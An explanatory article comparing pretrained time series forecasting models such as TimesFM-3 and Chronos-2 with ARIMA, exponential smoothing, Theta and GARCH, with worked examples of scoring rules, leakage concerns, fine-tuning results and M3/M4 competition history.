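# Do pretrained time series models forecast better than ARIMA and GARCH, and on which data?

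## Classical forecasting models and how forecasts are scored

Time series forecasting uses a quantity's recorded past to predict its future values, such as next month's electricity demand, next week's hospital admissions, or the size of tomorrow's price swings on a stock market. For decades forecasters have relied on small statistical models fitted to one series at a time. ARIMA is a standard choice for forecasting the level of a series, and GARCH for forecasting how widely it will swing. Since 2023 several laboratories have offered pretrained models as an alternative. These are neural networks that developers train on a very large collection of time series and that users then apply to new ones, often with no further training. Whether they forecast better than the older statistical models is disputed.

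The case for pretrained models rests largely on public benchmarks. On 31 August 2026 Google released TimesFM-3, a pretrained model with 330 million parameters. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, report that it ranks first among pretrained models on three such benchmarks. Their charts compare it with other pretrained models, so the ranking doesn't show whether it forecasts better than ARIMA. In answers to a journalist published six days before the release, *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman (2026) agrees that pretrained models change how organisations produce forecasts, but sees no demonstration yet that forecasts in general have become more accurate. He objects that papers often leave out statistical methods, tune them badly, or use a single method where the established benchmark is an average of several. He also objects to leakage, meaning that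 test data had already been in a model's training set. He cites a count by Meyer and colleagues, who found that of 401 datasets used across 22 pretrained models, only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) also argues that a pretrained model's accuracy on new series depends heavily on the domains in its training collection.

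Neither side is neutral, because Jain and Sen helped build TimesFM-3, and Hyndman co-designed the standard software for automatic ARIMA and the most common accuracy score. But the complaints are about method, and anyone with some knowledge of the statistical models and the scores can check them.

### Forecasting the level: ARIMA, ETS and Theta

A time series is a sequence of observations $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ in time order, usually at equal intervals. A forecast's horizon is the number of steps ahead it reaches. A trend is a lasting rise or fall in the level, and seasonality is a pattern that repeats with a fixed period $m$, such as 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern. A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time, so it has no trend or seasonality. A stationary series can still have cycles of irregular length. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the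 online textbook that Hyndman co-wrote, gives the example of Canadian lynx numbers, which rise and crash with the food supply at irregular intervals.

Differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one, makes many series stationary. Google's share price wandered through 2015, but its daily changes were indistinguishable from white noise, or uncorrelated random shocks. A series whose changes are white noise is a random walk, and its best forecast at every horizon is the last observed value, known as the naive forecast. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so next December's forecast is last December's figure. Both take almost no computation, and a model that cannot beat them is of little use.

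ARIMA adds two ingredients to differencing. The autoregressive part, AR, is a regression of the series on its own $p$ most recent values. The moving-average part, MA, uses the $q$ most recent forecast errors: if the last forecast was 5 too low and the coefficient is 0.4, the next forecast goes up by 2. The letter I stands for "integrated", the reverse of differencing, and $d$ counts how many times the forecaster differences the series. Writing $y'_t$ for the differenced series and $\varepsilon_t$ for white noise, ARIMA$(p,d,q)$ is

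$$y'_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i\, y'_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \theta_j\, \varepsilon_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t .$$

The naive forecast is ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant. Long-range forecasts depend on $d$ and the constant $c$. With $d=0$ and a constant, they settle at the mean of the data. With $d=1$, they level off if there is no constant and follow a straight line if there is one.

Seasonal data need a second set of terms that reach back whole seasons, and the notation becomes ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$. The capital letters count seasonal autoregressive terms, seasonal differences and seasonal error terms. With the backshift operator $B$, defined by $By_t = y_{t-1}$, a monthly model with one of everything reads

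$$(1-\phi B)(1-\Phi B^{12})(1-B)(1-B^{12})\,y_t = (1+\theta B)(1+\Theta B^{12})\,\varepsilon_t .$$

The two differencing factors multiply out to $y_t - y_{t-1} - y_{t-12} + y_{t-13}$. For a December figure, this is the change from November to December minus the change between the same two months a year earlier.

A forecast path takes only arithmetic. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, a comparison of TimesFM-3 with classical methods on generated data, use as their simplest process an AR(1) with coefficient 0.7, mean 100 and errors of standard deviation 2. The constant is then $100 \times (1-0.7) = 30$. Suppose the last observation is 110. Future errors are unknown, so the forecaster sets them to zero, and each forecast takes the place of the missing observation in the next step:

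- one step ahead: $30 + 0.7 \times 110 = 107$
- two steps: $30 + 0.7 \times 107 = 104.9$
- three steps: $30 + 0.7 \times 104.9 = 103.43$
- four steps: $30 + 0.7 \times 103.43 = 102.40$

Each step closes 30% of the remaining gap to the mean, and by the twelfth the forecast is 100.14. The 95% interval widens from 107 ± 3.9 at one step to 104.9 ± 4.8 at two, but its half-width never exceeds about 5.5. If the coefficient were 1 and the constant 0, the forecast would stay at 110 and the interval would widen without limit. In practice, such intervals tend to be too narrow because they allow for future shocks but not for error in the estimated coefficients or in the choice of model.

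Somebody has to choose $p$, $d$ and $q$. AutoARIMA is software that does so, and most versions descend from the procedure of Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*. The program first settles $d$ by repeating a statistical test of stationarity, the KPSS test, and differencing until the test no longer rejects. It then fits a handful of small models and keeps the one with the lowest AICc, a criterion that rewards fit and charges for complexity. With $k$ estimated parameters and likelihood $L$,

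$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}.$$

From there it raises or lowers $p$ and $q$ by one, moves to the new model whenever the criterion falls, and stops when no neighbouring model is better. This search can miss the best model, though the loss is often small. When OTexts tried 16 seasonal ARIMA models on two years of Australian corticosteroid sales, the model chosen by the default automatic search had a root mean squared error of 0.0630, compared with 0.0619 for the best of the 16 and 0.0668 for the worst.

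Exponential smoothing is the other widely used family. The methods date from the 1950s, but most of their statistical theory came decades later (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2008, *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*). The simplest version keeps a running estimate of the level, $\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$, and forecasts that level at every horizon. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a level of 100 and a new observation of 110, the level moves to 103. ETS, short for error, trend and seasonal, extends this with running estimates of the slope and the seasonal pattern. The errors may be additive, with a constant size, or multiplicative, growing in proportion to the level (OTexts, *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*). With the same smoothing weights, this choice changes the prediction intervals but not the point forecasts. AutoETS chooses among the variants by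 AICc. ETS and ARIMA overlap, but neither contains the other. Simple smoothing with additive errors is an ARIMA(0,1,1), while the multiplicative models have no ARIMA equivalent.

Theta is a simpler method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos introduced in 2000. The forecaster removes the seasonal pattern, fits a straight trend line to the data, and makes a second line by doubling the series' departures from that trend. The forecaster then extends the trend line, forecasts the second line by simple exponential smoothing, averages the two forecasts and puts the seasonal pattern back. In effect this is exponential smoothing with a drift of half the fitted slope, so the forecaster assumes that the trend will continue but weaken. Theta won the M3 forecasting competition.

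None of these models is reliably the best. In the OTexts examples, ETS forecasts Australia's population far more accurately than ARIMA, with a root mean squared error of 0.077 million against 0.194 million, while ARIMA is slightly better on the country's cement production. Since nobody knows in advance which method will win on a given series, forecasters often average several, and the average is usually harder to beat than any one of them. Part of the reason is that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If one method is 4 too high and another is 2 too low, their average is only 1 too high, and the absolute error of an average can never exceed the average of the absolute errors. Ebrahim and El-Kotory use the equal-weight mean of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA because, they say, competition organisers judge entries against such combinations. A paper that reports a win over AutoARIMA alone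 has therefore beaten a baseline that a competent forecaster could have strengthened with one line of code, which is what Hyndman means by a "de-ensembled" baseline.

ARIMA, ETS and Theta are normally local models, meaning each fit uses only one series, so a short history leaves little data for estimating the parameters. Pooled training fits one set of parameters to many series at once. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes pretraining as extending this pooling to whole collections of unrelated data.

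### Forecasting the spread: GARCH

An ARIMA model treats the size of its errors as constant. In financial markets that assumption fails visibly, because turbulent days cluster together and so do calm ones. Engle (2001), in *GARCH 101*, describes ARCH and GARCH models as the standard tools when the question is how large a model's errors will be. Let $u_t$ be the unexpected part of a day's return, the percentage change in price, and let $\sigma_t^2$ be its variance given everything known the day before. In the most common version, GARCH(1,1),

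$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha u_{t-1}^2 + \beta \sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

In a GARCH(1,1) model, today's variance is a constant $\omega$, plus $\alpha$ times yesterday's squared shock, plus $\beta$ times yesterday's variance. Because the shock is squared, a sharp fall and an equally sharp rise have the same effect. If $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, the variance has a finite long-run level of $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$.

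Ebrahim and El-Kotory generate one of their processes with a shock weight $\alpha$ of 0.1, a persistence weight $\beta$ of 0.85 and a constant of 0.1. These values give a long-run variance of $0.1/0.05 = 2$, or a typical daily move of about 1.4%. If yesterday's variance was 2 and the market fell by 4% more than expected, today's variance is $0.1 + 0.1 \times 16 + 0.85 \times 2 = 3.4$. If yesterday's return had matched expectations, today's variance would be 1.8, so one large shock raises the variance much more than one quiet day lowers it.

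For days further ahead, the shocks are unknown, but the expected value of each squared shock is that day's variance. *Forecasting Conditional Volatility from ARCH Models* shows by repeated substitution that the expected gap between the variance and its long-run level is multiplied by $\alpha+\beta$ each day. Here $\alpha+\beta$ is 0.95 and the initial gap is 1.4.

| Day of forecast | Gap to long-run level | Forecast variance |
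|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 2.88 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.53 |
| 60 | 0.07 | 2.07 |

Half the gap closes in 14.5 days, according to the half-life formula in Danielsson's *Financial Risk Forecasting* lecture slides. If the weights summed to 0.99, it would take about 70 days. The path resembles the AR(1) decay towards a long-run value above, but here the width of the forecast distribution decays rather than its centre.

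A forecaster can therefore use both models on one series, with an ARIMA equation for the level and a GARCH equation for the errors around it, and outperforming each is a different test. The generated process with these weights has exactly that form, so an ARIMA model of it gets the centre right but the spread wrong. On daily share returns, the centre is close to unpredictable, as the Google example suggests, and nearly all the forecastable structure is in the spread. A comparison with ARIMA on retail sales doesn't show whether a pretrained model forecasts better than GARCH.

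Researchers can score a sales forecast against actual sales, but they can't score a variance forecast this way because variance is never observed. They use a proxy instead, such as realized volatility, which measures a day's price variation from returns within the day. They often score the forecasts with a loss called QLIKE, which penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily than ones that are too high. Tests on realized volatility compare pretrained models with a regression called Log-HAR as well as with GARCH. Alternatively, researchers test forecasts of a quantity that depends on the spread of returns, such as Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability.

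### Scores for single numbers

The obvious way to compare accuracy across series of different sizes is by percentage error, and it breaks down on ordinary data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, show the failure on monthly returns of Walt Disney shares and on monthly sales of an industrial lubricant. Both series contain exact zeros, and dividing by zero produces infinite or undefined scores. Their remedy, the mean absolute scaled error or MASE, divides the average size of the forecast errors by the average error of the naive method on the past data:

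$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean of } |e_1|, \dots, |e_H|}{\text{mean of } |y_t-y_{t-m}| \text{ over the past data}}.$$

Here $e_h$ is the error of the forecast $h$ steps ahead, and $H$ is the horizon. For seasonal data, $m$ is the seasonal period, so the benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast; otherwise $m$ is 1.

Suppose the past values are 10, 12, 11, 14 and 13. The successive changes have sizes 2, 1, 3 and 1, with a mean of 1.75. A model forecasts 14 for each of the next three periods, and the outcomes are 15, 14 and 17. Its errors are 1, 0 and 3, with a mean of 1.33, so its MASE is $1.33/1.75 = 0.76$. The naive forecast, 13 throughout, has errors of 2, 1 and 4 and a MASE of 1.33. The naive method can score above 1 because the denominator measures one-step errors on past data while the numerator covers a longer horizon. A model with a MASE above 1 may therefore still have beaten the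 naive forecast over the test period, so it is safer to compare two methods' scores on the same series. The denominator is also noisier when the history is short. With 24 monthly observations it averages only 12 seasonal differences, and Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that, for one of their seasonal processes, it varied from sample to sample by 33% of its mean, against 9% with 200 observations.

The choice between absolute and squared error also determines which forecast scores best, because the median of a distribution minimises expected absolute error and the mean minimises expected squared error. The two are equal for a symmetric distribution but can differ greatly for skewed data, especially intermittent demand, where many periods have no sales. In another of the processes in *Foundation or Formula?*, a sale occurs in 30% of periods and averages 5 units when it does. The median demand is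 0, so a shop that stocked by the median would never order anything. The mean is 1.5. Always forecasting 0 gives an expected absolute error of 1.5, compared with about 2.1 for always forecasting 1.5. The mean does better on expected squared error, with 6.45 compared with 8.7 for the forecast of 0.

TimesFM-3 gives its median as its point forecast, whereas the ARIMA recursion computes a mean. MASE is based on absolute error, which the median minimizes in expectation, so on skewed series it gives TimesFM-3 an advantage that doesn't come from modeling the data better.

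### Scores for whole distributions

Most pretrained models, like ARIMA with its intervals, give a range of possible outcomes as well as one number. A forecast of the quantile at level $\tau$ is a value that the outcome should fall below with probability $\tau$. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores such a forecast $q$ against the outcome $y$:

$$\max\{\tau(y-q),\ (1-\tau)(q-y)\}.$$

If a 90% quantile forecast is 20 and the outcome is 25, the loss is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. If the outcome is 15, the loss is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. Because the loss penalizes a forecast nine times as much for being too low as for being too high by the same amount, the average loss is lowest when only one outcome in ten exceeds the forecast. At the 50% level, the loss is half the absolute error.

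The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, covers the entire distribution. It equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1, or equivalently

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. Lower is better. A forecast that gives 8 and 12 equal chances scores $2 - 1 = 1$ when the outcome is 12. A forecaster who had named 10 with certainty would score 2, since for a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error. Stating a spread honestly earns credit, and a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one believed.

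Researchers often approximate the CRPS from a few quantiles. TimesFM-3 returns nine, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so a score built from them doesn't assess the forecast beyond those two percentiles. That may be enough for stocking shelves, but market risk depends mostly on the worst 1% or 5% of days, and a good score on nine deciles is weak evidence that a model forecasts those losses well.

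### Testing on the past

How well a model fits its training data is a poor guide to how well it forecasts. The ARIMA model for Australian cement has a MASE of 0.55 on its training data and 1.27 on the ten quarters after it. Forecasters therefore hold back the end of a series and score the model on that. If they split the series at only one date, called a fixed origin, the score depends on what happened after that date. In rolling-origin testing, they fit the model on the data up to one date, score its forecast, then move the date forward and repeat. In the OTexts population example, the first fit uses ten years of data, each forecast reaches one year ahead, and the training data then grows by a year. Hewamalage and colleagues (2023), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, warn that designing such tests is harder than in most machine learning, because observations depend on one another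 and the process behind them may change.

For ARIMA, a rolling-origin test reproduces the forecaster's real position, because each refit uses only data from before the origin. The test can't guarantee this for a pretrained network, whose parameters are already fixed. If the developers trained the network in 2025, a test with an origin in early 2020 may score it on months that were in its training set. Even a series that was never in the training set can share a shock such as COVID with hundreds that were. Hyndman still recommends rolling-origin tests on an organisation's own data over any public leaderboard, but also warns that comparisons on historical data are a poor guide to new data. Only outcomes that came after a network's training set are certain to be absent from it.

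## How a pretrained forecasting model works

Developers fit a pretrained model's coefficients, called weights, before the user supplies any data, so the user's series is only an input. Jain and Sen outline how TimesFM-3 turns that input into a forecast. Ebrahim and El-Kotory add details from the model card and the configuration file of the released weights.

### One monthly series through TimesFM-3

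Suppose a shop has eight years of monthly sales, 96 values with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40, and needs forecasts for the next twelve months.

TimesFM-3 first normalises the series, because the same weights have to handle both sales in the hundreds and web traffic in the millions. The simplest normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If sales have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40, sales of 280 become $(280-200)/40 = 2$. The software reverses this step after forecasting, so an output of 1.5 becomes sales of 260. TimesFM-3 uses an iterative version of this procedure and also subtracts a straight line from series with a strong trend.

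Some models also compress extreme values. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on models from The Forecasting Company, follows Amazon's Chronos-2 in passing each normalised value through the inverse hyperbolic sine. This function is nearly linear around zero and grows like a logarithm further out, so sales of 280 become 1.44 instead of 2, and an unusually high month of 600 becomes 3.0 instead of 10.

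Next, TimesFM-3 cuts the 96 values into three patches of 32 months and converts each patch into a token, a vector of 1,280 numbers. Because 32 months isn't a whole number of years, the same calendar month falls at different positions in each patch. If the data start in January, December is at positions 12 and 24 of the first patch, 4, 16 and 28 of the second, and 8, 20 and 32 of the third. Ebrahim and El-Kotory don't give the model a seasonal period either, so any yearly pattern in the forecast has to come from the values. A series of 24 months fills only part of one patch, and the software pads the rest with zeros and marks them as missing.

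The tokens then pass through 20 layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most pretrained models. Its central operation is attention, a weighted average of tokens in which the weights depend on what the tokens contain. By multiplying tokens by learned matrices, the network computes a query vector $q_i$ for patch $i$, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each patch $j$. In the standard form, the result for patch $i$ is

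$$\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If the scaled products for the third patch are 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the latest patch dominates. Once fitted, an ARIMA model applies the same coefficient to a given lag at every date. Attention weights change with the data.

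The restriction $j \le i$ means that each patch uses information only from itself and earlier patches. Layers that work along time in this way alternate with layers that combine tokens from different series over the same stretch of time. With a single series, the cross-series layers have nothing to combine. If the shop also supplied its past visitor numbers, the sales tokens could use information from them too.

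TimesFM-3 appends masked placeholders for the future months, and its layers fill them all in during one pass. It outputs nine quantiles for each month, so a year's forecast consists of 108 numbers. Each output patch covers 64 steps, so one patch is enough for twelve months. For longer horizons, the model blends output patches where they overlap, according to Meyer, Sole and colleagues. Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch at a time and used each forecast as input for the next, which allowed errors to accumulate.

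### Fixed weights and a changing context

The forecast is a function of the observed values, $\hat y_{T+1:T+H} = f_\theta(y_{1:T})$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. An ARIMA forecast has the same form, but its $\theta$ is a few coefficients that the software estimates from $y_{1:T}$. For the shop's series, AutoARIMA would estimate the coefficients of every model it tries from the 96 observed values. TimesFM-3 takes the same 96 values as input but does not change any of its 330,710,976 weights.

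Analysts don't have to refit a pretrained model when new data arrive. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, Brini (2026) re-estimates every econometric model daily on the latest 1,000 trading days, but for the pretrained models only moves the context forward by a day. This means analysts don't have to estimate coefficients from a short series. But they also lose coefficients they can interpret, such as an autoregressive coefficient of 0.7. Ebrahim and El-Kotory note that TimesFM-3's weights have no individual interpretation.

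Developers set the weights by making the network forecast values they already have. They hide part of a training series, score the network's quantiles against the hidden values, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. They repeat this across the whole collection. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) reports that the TimesFM line, Chronos-2, TiRex and the latest Tiny Time Mixers all train on quantile loss, which researchers also use to score forecasts. TimesFM-3 also uses contiguous patch masking, which blanks out runs of neighbouring patches so that the task resembles forecasting a long horizon. The technique comes from *TiRex* (2025), which presents a forecaster built on a recurrent network.

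### How current models differ

The first models of this kind were less alike than today's. TimeGPT, from 2023, is a transformer with an encoder that processes past values and a decoder that produces the forecast. It was trained on more than 100 billion rows of data, according to Nixtla's *TimeGPT-1-long-horizon*. Lag-Llama, from the same year, has only about 2.5 million weights and takes values at selected lags as its inputs. The first TimesFM came out in February 2024 and was trained on 100 billion real observations, according to Sen and Zhou (2024) in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*. The first versions of Chronos and Moirai followed that year.

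Current models range from under a million weights to billions. The sizes below come from The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), Laglil and colleagues, Brini, and Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026).

| Model | Maker | Weights | Network | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 331 million | Transformer | Nine quantiles |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 120 million | Transformer | Quantiles |
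| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 82.5 million | Recurrent | Quantiles |
| Toto 2.0 | Datadog | Up to 2.45 billion | Transformer | Quantiles |
| Tiny Time Mixers, release 2.1 | IBM | Under 1 million | Multilayer perceptrons | One value |
| Timestral | Mistral | 5 to 209 million | Attention-based | Quantiles |

The first Chronos treated a series like text. It divided the range of possible values into intervals and replaced each observation with its interval's label, so the shop's 96 months would become 96 tokens. The intervals cover a fixed range, and Laglil and colleagues point out that this works badly for strongly trending series because the forecast cannot leave the range. Patches keep the actual numbers and shorten the sequence, since each patch covers several observations. Without the causal restriction, attention over 96 tokens involves 9,216 pairs, compared with nine for three patches. Moirai used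 longer patches for data recorded every minute than for monthly data. Its successor uses a single patch size, as do Chronos-2 and Toto.

**Other networks.** TiRex-2, released in July 2026, replaces attention along time with xLSTM, a recurrent network that updates a running summary with each patch. The model can therefore take in a new observation without processing the whole history again, and *TiRex-2* (2026) reports that each update takes the same amount of computation however long the context grows. Tiny Time Mixers mixes information within and between patches using multilayer perceptrons, which are simple stacks of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, instead of recurrence. The version Brini tests, which IBM trained on squared error, accepts at most 512 past values and returns a single forecast. IBM has since released TTM-R3, which returns quantiles and, according to IBM Research, can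 perform thousands of forecasts or other tasks per second.

Even the larger models don't necessarily need a graphics processor. On an ordinary server processor, the version of Timestral with 209 million weights forecasts one day from three weeks of 15-minute data in 140 milliseconds, and the version with 5 million weights does so in 10 milliseconds. TimesFM-3 is harder to use commercially because Google licenses the released weights for non-commercial use only.

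**One pass or several.** Forecasting the whole horizon at once avoids feeding errors back into the model. However, the Timer-S1 paper argues that distant steps depend on nearer ones and should therefore get more computation, so its network of 8.3 billion weights adds a further block of layers for each later patch. Mistral objects to training by masking, because a patch hidden for the network to practise forecasting is also missing from the context for later forecasts. Its model, Timestral, keeps the full history in the sequence and adds separate forecast tokens that draw on it.

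**Sampled paths or quantiles.** Lag-Llama, Moirai and the first Toto output the parameters of a probability distribution, from which the software samples possible future paths. Most newer models output quantiles directly, which is simpler and takes less computation. But quantiles describe each step separately. Suppose sales in each of two months follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, so that the 90th percentile for each month is 112.8. If the months are independent, the 90th percentile of their total is 218.1. If they always move together, it is 225.6. The monthly quantiles are identical in both cases, so a shop ordering stock for both months can't work out the 90th percentile of total sales from them. With sampled paths, it could add the two months in each path and take the 90th percentile of the totals.

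**Related series and covariates.** A covariate is an additional series that may help with the forecast. Some covariates, such as visitor numbers, are known only for the past, while others, such as holidays or planned promotions, are also known for the future. ARIMA can include covariates as extra regressors, but it must estimate their effects from the series at hand. TimesFM-3 infers the relationship from the context without changing its weights. In an example by Jain and Sen, the model receives a promotion calendar along with past ice cream sales, and its forecast rises by about 20% on each promotion day.

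Known-future inputs, such as promotions, make attention across series harder to design. If promotion tokens could draw on future sales during training and then pass that information backwards in time, the network would have access to the values it is being trained to predict. TiRex-2 and t0 therefore let sales tokens draw on promotion tokens, but not the reverse.

How well current models use covariates is uncertain. On fev-bench, a public benchmark, Meyer, Sole and colleagues ran the smaller t0 model with and without them. Known-future covariates raised its skill, which measures improvement over the seasonal naive forecast, by 6.3 percentage points across 30 tasks. Where only past covariates were available, the gain was 2.7 points. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) used much simpler tests, including steady trends, periodic signals and covariates that lead the target. Nearly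 perfect forecasts should be possible on all of these, but Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto often fell short. They also underused leading indicators in real sensor data. Stein's results don't cover TimesFM-3 or Timestral, but they show that a model can accept covariates without using them well.

### What the training data contain

Google trained TimesFM-3 on more than a trillion observations, including the pretraining collection of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, and synthetic series. Other collections include energy, weather, retail and transport data. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, trained the first Toto on more than two trillion observations, about three quarters of them from its own monitoring data.

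Synthetic series come from formulas instead of measurements. For Chronos, Amazon drew random curves from Gaussian processes, a family of probability models for whole functions. Datadog combined trends that change slope, sine waves and ARMA processes, which are ARIMA processes without differencing. Some pretrained models have therefore trained on the kind of data for which ARIMA is exactly the right model. Synthetic data matter even more for covariates, because few real collections contain many well-documented related series. Chronos-2 learned to handle several series and covariates entirely from generated examples, and TiRex-2 trained on series that were artificially linked to one another for the same purpose.

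Little of this training data is financial. Brini reviewed the papers behind nine pretrained models and found that, wherever the papers allow a count, finance and economics make up at most 0.09% of the training observations, except in Sundial, where they make up 1.02%. The 0.09% figure is for Moirai-MoE, a variant of Moirai, and amounts to about 25 million of its 27.6 billion observations. Most of the financial and economic series in these collections are competition and macroeconomic data. None of the papers reports realized volatility among the training data, although several don't fully document their collections. If these models forecast volatility well, they probably do so by applying patterns from other fields.

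### Zero-shot use and fine-tuning

In zero-shot use, the forecaster supplies a context and runs the model without further training. *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift of effort from training a model for each task to constructing the right context. In *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners*, Sen and Zhou (2025) continue a model's pretraining so that it can adapt to example series in its context.

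Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Full fine-tuning continues training on the target data and adjusts all the weights, which risks overfitting, where the model learns chance patterns in a small dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how the weights can change. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that an input $x$ produces $Wx + BAx$. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 numbers to learn instead of a million.

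Laglil and colleagues compared these options on 95 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon from GIFT-Eval. They chose Chronos-2 and TTM-R3 because, of the five leading pretrained models on 9 April 2026, only these two were available for fine-tuning and free of test leakage. Each fine-tuning run could use up to 4,000 update steps, and they did not adjust the settings for individual datasets. The scores below approximate the CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 matches that forecast.

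| Dataset size | Chronos-2 zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | TTM-R3 zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.477 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.531 |
| Medium | 0.364 | 0.387 | 0.357 | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.398 |
| Large | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.301 | 0.355 | 0.350 | 0.352 |

On small datasets, full fine-tuning made Chronos-2's score 36% worse, and LoRA made it 13% worse. LoRA improved the score by 2% on medium datasets and 3% on large ones. Full fine-tuning was less harmful to the much smaller TTM-R3 but improved it little. LoRA usually gave worse results with 20% of the training data than with all of it.

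The abstract's statement that fine-tuning "consistently improves forecasting accuracy" is too strong for these results. LoRA on the full training data, the best method overall for Chronos-2, beat zero-shot use in eight of the 15 combinations of field and horizon, lost in six and tied in one. It helped on health data, where the score fell from 0.360 to 0.341, but made forecasts worse at every horizon on energy data. LoRA's percentage error was also higher than that of zero-shot use for all three dataset sizes. Laglil and colleagues report that zero-shot Chronos-2 was best in only five of the 15 combinations, but that count compares one zero-shot score with the best of three fine-tuned ones, and a forecaster has to choose a method before seeing the test results.

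The gains may have been limited because every dataset used the same settings and both models had already trained on part of GIFT-Eval's training data. A company with private data unlike anything in the training collections could gain more from fine-tuning. The model could also become less accurate on other data, since Stein found that fine-tuning Chronos-2 on some simple patterns made it worse at others.

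A safer approach is to fine-tune a model and use the fine-tuned version only where it performs best on held-back data. *TW3Cast* (Rochet, 2026) did this with lightly fine-tuned versions of Chronos-2, TiRex and Toto. For each of GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations, it chose a model or a blend by a test on the training data. Its average rank on MASE was 19.4 among 130 entries, compared with 33.8 for the best single model without fine-tuning.

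## The M4 competition and where today's pretrained models would have placed

Entrants in forecasting competitions had tried training one model on many series before any laboratory released a pretrained forecaster. The largest early test was M4 in 2018, the fourth of the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. The organisers publish the past values of a set of real series, collect forecasts, and score them against later values they held back. Competitors tune their own methods, so nobody can win by running a rival's method badly. The M4 forecasts are public, so researchers can compare newer models with them.

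### Simple methods before M4

M3, published in 2000, used 3,003 series. Its main score was the symmetric percentage error,

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200\%}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|}.$$

Although the "s" stands for "symmetric", sMAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%.

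Theta won M3 with an average sMAPE of 13.0% over horizons of up to 18 steps. An ARIMA entry scored 14.0% and an automated neural network 14.1%. Naive2, which applies the naive forecast to seasonally adjusted data, scored 15.5%. In a follow-up competition on M3 monthly data, reported in 2011, none of the 22 neural networks and related methods beat Theta.

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) repeated the comparison on 1,045 monthly M3 series. The last 18 months of each series were held back to test eight statistical methods and ten machine learning methods. The machine learning methods were less accurate on both sMAPE and MASE and at every horizon, and they required much more computation.

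The study's design partly explains this result. Makridakis and colleagues fitted their standard network to one series at a time, as forecasters do with ARIMA. The network had five past values as inputs, eleven hidden units and 78 coefficients, so it could easily overfit series that were only 81 to 126 months long. The study was therefore a fair test of neural networks fitted to individual series, but it didn't test networks trained on many series together.

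### M4's design and results

The University of Nicosia's M4 competition ran from January to May 2018 with 100,000 series from business, industry, economics, finance and demography. Monthly series numbered 48,000. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series together made up 95% of the data, and the rest were weekly, daily or hourly. Competitors had to forecast 18 steps ahead for monthly data, 8 for quarterly, 13 for weekly and 48 for hourly. They received the values without dates, so they could not use holidays or other outside information. Critics objected that businesses often have such information, and that they forecast far more weekly and daily series than M4 contained.

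The organisers ranked entries by the overall weighted average, OWA, which compares a method's sMAPE and MASE with those of Naive2:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right).$$

Suppose a method has an sMAPE of 7.82% where Naive2 has 9.22%, and a MASE of 0.889 where Naive2 has 1.092. The ratios of the method's errors to Naive2's are 0.848 and 0.814. The OWA is their average, 0.831, or about 17% less error than Naive2.

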